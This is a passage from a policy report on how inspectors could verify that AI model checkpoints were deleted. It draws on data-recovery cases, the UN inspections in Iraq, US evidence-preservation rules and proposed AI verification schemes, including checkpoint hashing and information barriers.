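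The engineers were lucky that the disks had not warped, the drive was only about half full, and the worst damage was in areas that held no data. The drive was also old, with a capacity of a few hundred megabytes. A 30 TB drive holds at least 75,000 times as much, so a scratch of the same size would destroy far more data. Its heads also need a much smoother surface.

In late 2001, the German company Convar told reporters that it had retrieved all the data from most of the drives it had received from the ruins of the World Trade Center, even though fine dust had got into them. This is the company's account of its own work, but it is consistent with the Columbia case. A drive that looks unrecoverable may still be readable if its disks are in one piece.

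These drives broke by accident, and nobody had tried to erase or grind the disks, so the cases are a good guide to what inspectors might recover after a fire, a collapse or a hurried attack with a hammer. They don't show that anyone can read small fragments of a disk.

### What debris can still show

Even unreadable debris can help inspectors work out what equipment a site had. Hard drives leave pieces of disk, strong magnets and motor parts, while flash drives leave pieces of circuit board and silicon. Each hard drive normally has one spindle motor, so inspectors can count coarsely shredded drives by their motors. If the pieces are too small to count, inspectors can weigh the debris. A hard drive weighs about 700 grams, so 70 kg of hard-drive debris represents around 100 drives.

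Inspectors who know the number and type of drives can calculate the most data they could have held. A hundred 30 TB drives could have stored 3 petabytes, or about 214 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Inspectors could not tell from this whether the drives had held checkpoints, training text or nothing.

Serial numbers are more useful because they identify individual drives. They appear on the label, often as a bar code, and may survive bending, drilling and coarse shredding. They will not survive a 2 mm disintegrator, so inspectors would then depend on certificates and any storage server logs that list the drives. A log could also show which server a drive belonged to and when the drive stopped responding. If 50 drives from the checkpoint store disappeared the day after the site received notice of an inspection, routine failure would be an unlikely explanation.

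Inspectors can compare the serial numbers with purchase records, preferably the manufacturer's or seller's and not only the owner's. Suppose these records show the site received 3,000 drives. Inspectors find 2,880 in the racks and 60 in the debris, and the manufacturer confirms the site returned 40 under warranty. The other 20 are missing. At 30 TB each, they could hold about 42 full checkpoints.

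An owner could try to account for missing drives by shredding old, empty ones and presenting the pieces as the missing drives. Fine debris makes this easier because it has no serial numbers. Inspectors could check whether the materials and markings match the models the site bought, but an owner with spare drives of the same models could pass this check.

Purchase records also miss storage built into other equipment. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a "statement of volatility", in which a vendor can identify the parts of a product that may hold sensitive data. Inspectors could use these statements to look for a server's smaller storage devices, which staff may have forgotten when they destroyed the main drives.

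Hatfield (2022) describes hard-drive shredding as widespread and complains that it prevents reuse and the recovery of rare-earth magnets. But Chandramouli and colleagues report that many organizations now find destruction less acceptable. If more sites erase and reuse their drives, large amounts of fresh drive debris will become less common, and inspectors will have more reason to ask for an explanation when they find it.

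## Past inspections, court orders and proposals for AI agreements

No public record appears to exist of an inspector recovering a deleted AI model. The closest precedents come from Iraq, where UN weapons inspectors worked with seized computers and disks on and off from 1991 to 2003. How much they could learn depended mainly on their access, and other people drew firm conclusions from the fact that some drives were missing.

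### Computers in the Iraq inspections

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site and see any document. A new body, UNSCOM, looked for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated nuclear work. Kelley (2023), who twice directed the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, describes these terms in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* as among the most intrusive ever forced on a defeated state.

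Even with these rights, inspectors could not always read what they seized. Some documents were on 8-inch floppy disks from Wang word processors, and the IAEA team had no machine that could read them. The team had Iraq's monitoring agency download and translate the files, which were dull administrative material. If the Iraqi agency had left anything out, the team would have been unlikely to notice. Inspectors at a training cluster would have the same problem if they had to use the owner's equipment to read the drives.

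Computers became more important to inspectors as Iraq moved its records off paper. In January 1997, inspectors copied a program from Iraqi computers that could simulate missiles with a range of up to 985 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Inspectors Find Iraqi Missile Research*. The UN limit was 93 miles. UN officials took the program as a sign that Iraq was interested in long-range missiles but said they had no evidence that it was building any.

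Another article from later that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Hiding Arms Data on Computers Made in America*, contains the clearest reference to deleted data. It reports that UNSCOM's computer specialists often found material on hard drives that Iraqis had copied to disks and then erased. Inspectors called this the "Oliver North problem", after the White House official who shredded papers about the Iran-Contra affair, though the information was later found in a computer system. UNSCOM also regularly found purged computers at the sites it visited. The article relies on unnamed officials and doesn't say what the specialists recovered, how much of it was readable or how they recovered it.

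### The hard drives copied in 2003

The best-documented case dates from the last weeks before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. By then, the IAEA had carried out 237 inspections at about 148 places in under four months, it told the Security Council (IAEA 2003). Some of the last inspections were at Baghdad trading companies that press reports had linked to nuclear purchases.

Kelley explains that a French-led team copied every bit on the companies' hard drives and took the copies away to search. If the team had searched the computers in the office, the staff could have learned its search terms and methods by watching. The team made two copies of each drive and calculated a hash. It gave one copy to the Iraqi authorities in a container sealed by the IAEA, so that Iraq could later check whether anybody had tampered with the other.

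According to a participant, the records helped Iraq by showing that the aluminium tubes the US government had called centrifuge parts were for rockets, that the suspicious ring magnets were for loudspeakers, and that none of the transactions was nuclear-related. In a letter to the Security Council, Iraq's UN ambassador also recorded an IAEA visit to a state trading company on 3 March (Aldouri, 2003).

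Kelley does not mention any attempt to recover deleted files. A complete copy of a hard drive would have included deleted files that had not been overwritten, so the team may have had such files but not needed them. Copying a modern flash drive the same way would miss the stale pages. The team also had unusually good conditions, since these were office computers and Iraq expected the records to clear it.

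Keeping the evidence safe proved harder than collecting it. The threat of war forced the team to leave before it finished. Afterwards, an FBI search team found drives in Baghdad that were still under IAEA seals. The IAEA asked for them back but never received them.

### What people concluded from Iraq's missing drives

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that somebody had replaced the hard drives of computers at Iraqi weapons facilities. Route Fifty's *Significa* (2003) quotes his explanation: "There's only one answer to the why: to deceive, to hide".

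After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. David Kay told Congress that October that the group had found a pattern of deliberate destruction (*Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*, 2003). At the headquarters of Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council, fire had damaged the floors above the basement but not the basement itself, yet somebody had burned selected documents there and destroyed the computers' hard drives. Looters would have taken the computers to sell, so Kay concluded that somebody had wanted to keep the contents from the invading forces.

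That conclusion about motive was reasonable, but it did not show what had been on the drives. By January 2004, Kay no longer expected the search to find significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kay Revives Fracas Over U.S. Intelligence on Iraq*. The group's final report found no such stocks and no revived weapons programmes, though it did not rule out small quantities, as the UN's inspectors noted in UNMOVIC (2004). A government about to fall has many things to hide besides weapons. At a party intelligence building, where somebody had also destroyed selected drives, the burned binders seem to have held financial and intelligence records.

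UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, determined that while inspectors were away, Iraq had developed a missile that broke the UN's limits. Destroyed drives were therefore weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, because a weapons programme, a smaller violation and ordinary state secrecy would each explain them about equally well.

Iraq had also hurt its own case by destroying weapons and documents in 1991 with no inspectors present. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that this made a full accounting impossible and left Iraq trying to prove a negative. More than ten years later, inspectors still could not confirm a senior scientist's statement that officials had ordered the destruction of bacteria kept for making biological weapons. A company that quietly deleted a prohibited model to comply with a new agreement would face the same difficulty. It would do better to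 declare the model first and delete it while inspectors watched.

Important records can also be lost through carelessness. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its own files on the daily work of its inspections in South Africa. Some of them were found in 2008 and then shredded.

### When erasure should count against a site

The argument for penalizing unexplained erasure is that the owner controls the evidence and, without a penalty, has an incentive to erase anything incriminating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. An agreement could treat unexplained erasure in either of these ways.

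The argument against a ban on deletion is that honest companies erase data constantly. A trillion-parameter training run that saved 1,800 checkpoints of 14 TB each would need about 25 petabytes of storage to keep them all. Each stored copy could also be stolen. Companies also delete data to protect privacy, and some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option under which they do not keep prompts.

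Both arguments have force, and which is stronger depends on the circumstances of the erasure. Suppose, using invented percentages, that inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a site broke the agreement. If 90 percent of violators and 60 percent of honest sites delete their old checkpoints, finding that a site has deleted them raises the chance only to about 14 percent. But suppose the site wiped its drives the day after it received notice of an inspection, against its own written policy. If half of violators but only 1 percent of honest sites would do that, the chance rises from 10 percent to about 85 percent. Inspectors should therefore ask for a site's retention policy before they look at its drives.

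US courts make a similar distinction. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and nobody can restore or replace it, so it may not apply if a backup survives. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information and was not merely careless.

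An AI agreement could borrow this structure, but it would have to specify when the duty to preserve data begins, since there is no lawsuit to anticipate. If the duty began only with notice of an inspection, a site could legally erase everything the day before notice arrived. Starting the duty with each large training run would cover the most important checkpoints but cost more. Intent would also be hard to prove against a state laboratory if inspectors could not compel its staff to testify.

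Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings, which would give inspectors options between accusing the site and ignoring the erasure. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious facility, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could ask the site to switch off its AI chips during the investigation. Other parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that a state could not hide one large violation behind a series of ambiguous ones.

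### What AI proposals say about stored records

Most published plans for verifying AI agreements aim to collect evidence while chips are running. An early example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), covers ten methods, including inspections of data centres and AI developers. Inspectors would check the chips' activity logs and examine records and transcripts of large training runs. Wasil and colleagues warn that a site could doctor its logs, but they do not discuss deleted checkpoints or forensic recovery.

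Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centres that keep a register of the work each chip has done. Inspectors would re-run some of that work in a computing centre that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. A secure processor attached to each chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory. Much of this technology still needs years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for it in the meantime.

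Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. None of these is an examination of storage drives, but examining drives could support several of them, for example by confirming a whistleblower's account of a secret training run. Baker and colleagues list cluster management staff among those who would know about undeclared training. These staff may also know who ordered a deletion.

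Forensic recovery would be most useful where this monitoring did not exist or had failed, such as for a training run that finished before the agreement took effect. It cannot easily replace saved records, because to re-run a stretch of training, inspectors need the checkpoint from its start and the data used in it. A few recovered fragments of either would not be enough.

### A duty to preserve checkpoints

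An agreement could require sites to keep a sample of checkpoints instead of all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to do this for other sensitive data. The owner sends inspectors a hash of each item, and inspectors pick at random which items the owner must store. If the owner later swapped an item, its hash would no longer match.

For the run with 1,800 checkpoints, this would mean sending 1,800 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 58 KB in total. If inspectors chose 90 of the checkpoints, the site would keep each one in full (14 TB), plus the 16-bit weights of the next checkpoint (2 TB), to allow re-running. This comes to 1.44 petabytes, which fits on 48 hard drives of 30 TB each. The choice would have to be automatic and fast, because the cluster may delete a checkpoint within hours.

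The site would have to keep the weights as well as the hashes because a re-run may not reproduce the weights exactly. Baker and colleagues explain that chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The hashes would then not match, but comparing the two sets of weights would show that they were nearly the same. They also note that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure, so some developers could avoid the problem.

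A developer would send no hashes from a secret training run, so the duty to send them would not reveal the run directly. But it would give inspectors something to compare remnants with. If weights they found on a drive resembled none of the declared models, the drive's owner would have to explain where the weights came from.

Preservation also conflicts with privacy. In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chatbot outputs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The obligation to keep new outputs ended that September. Checkpoints reveal less private information than chat logs, although models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data. To limit the risk, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting stored data, keeping it in the owner's country, and holding it only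 briefly, perhaps for days, if nothing looks wrong. Keeping data for days would suit continuous monitoring but would leave little for inspectors who arrive months after a training run.

### Proving that no copy remains

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2023, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the products of its facial recognition system and to tell third parties to delete theirs.

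Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so company staff who sign one have a strong reason to tell the truth, but the statement does not show that no copy exists. The Rite Aid order shows how far the data may have spread, since the company could only direct others to delete what they held.

Arms inspectors have also been unable to confirm that no other copies exist. Libya gave up a set of nuclear weapon drawings in 2004, and Kelley writes that nobody can know whether they were the only copies. A model is even easier to duplicate. Blank drives and sanitization certificates, however many there are, cannot prove an owner's claim to have deleted every copy, although finding one would disprove it.

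Supervised deletion works best when inspectors have monitored the weights from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from ever leaving a data centre, mainly so that others can monitor how the model is used. This would also make a later claim that the weights were deleted easier to believe, because inspectors would have fewer places to search.

### Drives that leave the site

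Owners who want to keep a model have no reason to erase it if they can carry it away. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips and then take it home. Carrying the drives avoided a slow, conspicuous internet transfer.

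The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model (2 TB) fit on one pocket-sized flash drive, and a full 14 TB checkpoint fits on a single large hard drive. At 1 gigabyte a second, copying the weights takes about 33 minutes. Wasil and colleagues propose using customs records to track AI chips, but a traveller carrying one ordinary drive would not stand out in those records.

Kay reported that Iraqi scientists had hidden nuclear programme documents and equipment in their homes, and that some weapons staff had left the country and might have taken evidence with them.

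If staff copy a model and then delete the original, the remaining drives look the same as they would after an ordinary deletion. Inspectors would have to look for other signs of copying, such as server logs showing that an external drive was connected or that the whole checkpoint was read in one long pass, or drives whose serial numbers are missing from the racks. Interviews may be more productive, because at least one person must have handled the drive that holds the copy.

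### Searching drives without taking their secrets

The complete copying that worked in Baghdad would alarm any AI company, because a copy of its checkpoint store would give inspectors the weights, which are the product of the whole training run, and any code and training data on the same drives.

Past inspectorates did not always protect the information they held. Kelley describes how a US Army team published part of Iraq's declaration of its nuclear programme, including sensitive information on bomb design. The IAEA's inspectors asked the United States to take it down, but it is unclear how many people had already copied it. Kelley also reports that UNSCOM let some missile inspectors plant sensors that had nothing to do with their mandate, which ruined its reputation. The owner of a drive might therefore refuse to hand it over for fear of leaks or spying, even if they had broken no rules.

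Nuclear negotiators tried to solve a similar problem with information barriers, which are machines that examine a secret object and report only a conclusion. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on them from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but the system was never put into use. Russia and the United States might have accepted the remaining loopholes between themselves, but they judged the risk of weapon designs leaking to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons too high.

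Matching suits this approach well, because a program that searches the site's servers for pieces of a known model can report a single yes or no. Baker and colleagues also prefer yes-or-no results, warning that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some training data. Before the program ran, the owner would have to check that it sent nothing else, and the inspectors would have to check that it could not be fooled. The inspectors would also need to keep the list of models they are searching for secret, since it would show the owner what they suspect.

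Full recovery is much harder to reconcile with confidentiality, because someone has to reassemble the weights and run the model, and laboratory staff who remove flash chips from a drive will see any unencrypted data on them. The parties could set up the laboratory at the site, with guards from both sides, and let inspectors leave with only the test results. They could also adapt the French team's method by locking copies of the drives in a room there under both sides' seals and examining the copies only if a dispute arose. The owner could still break in and destroy the copies, but would then have to explain the broken seals.
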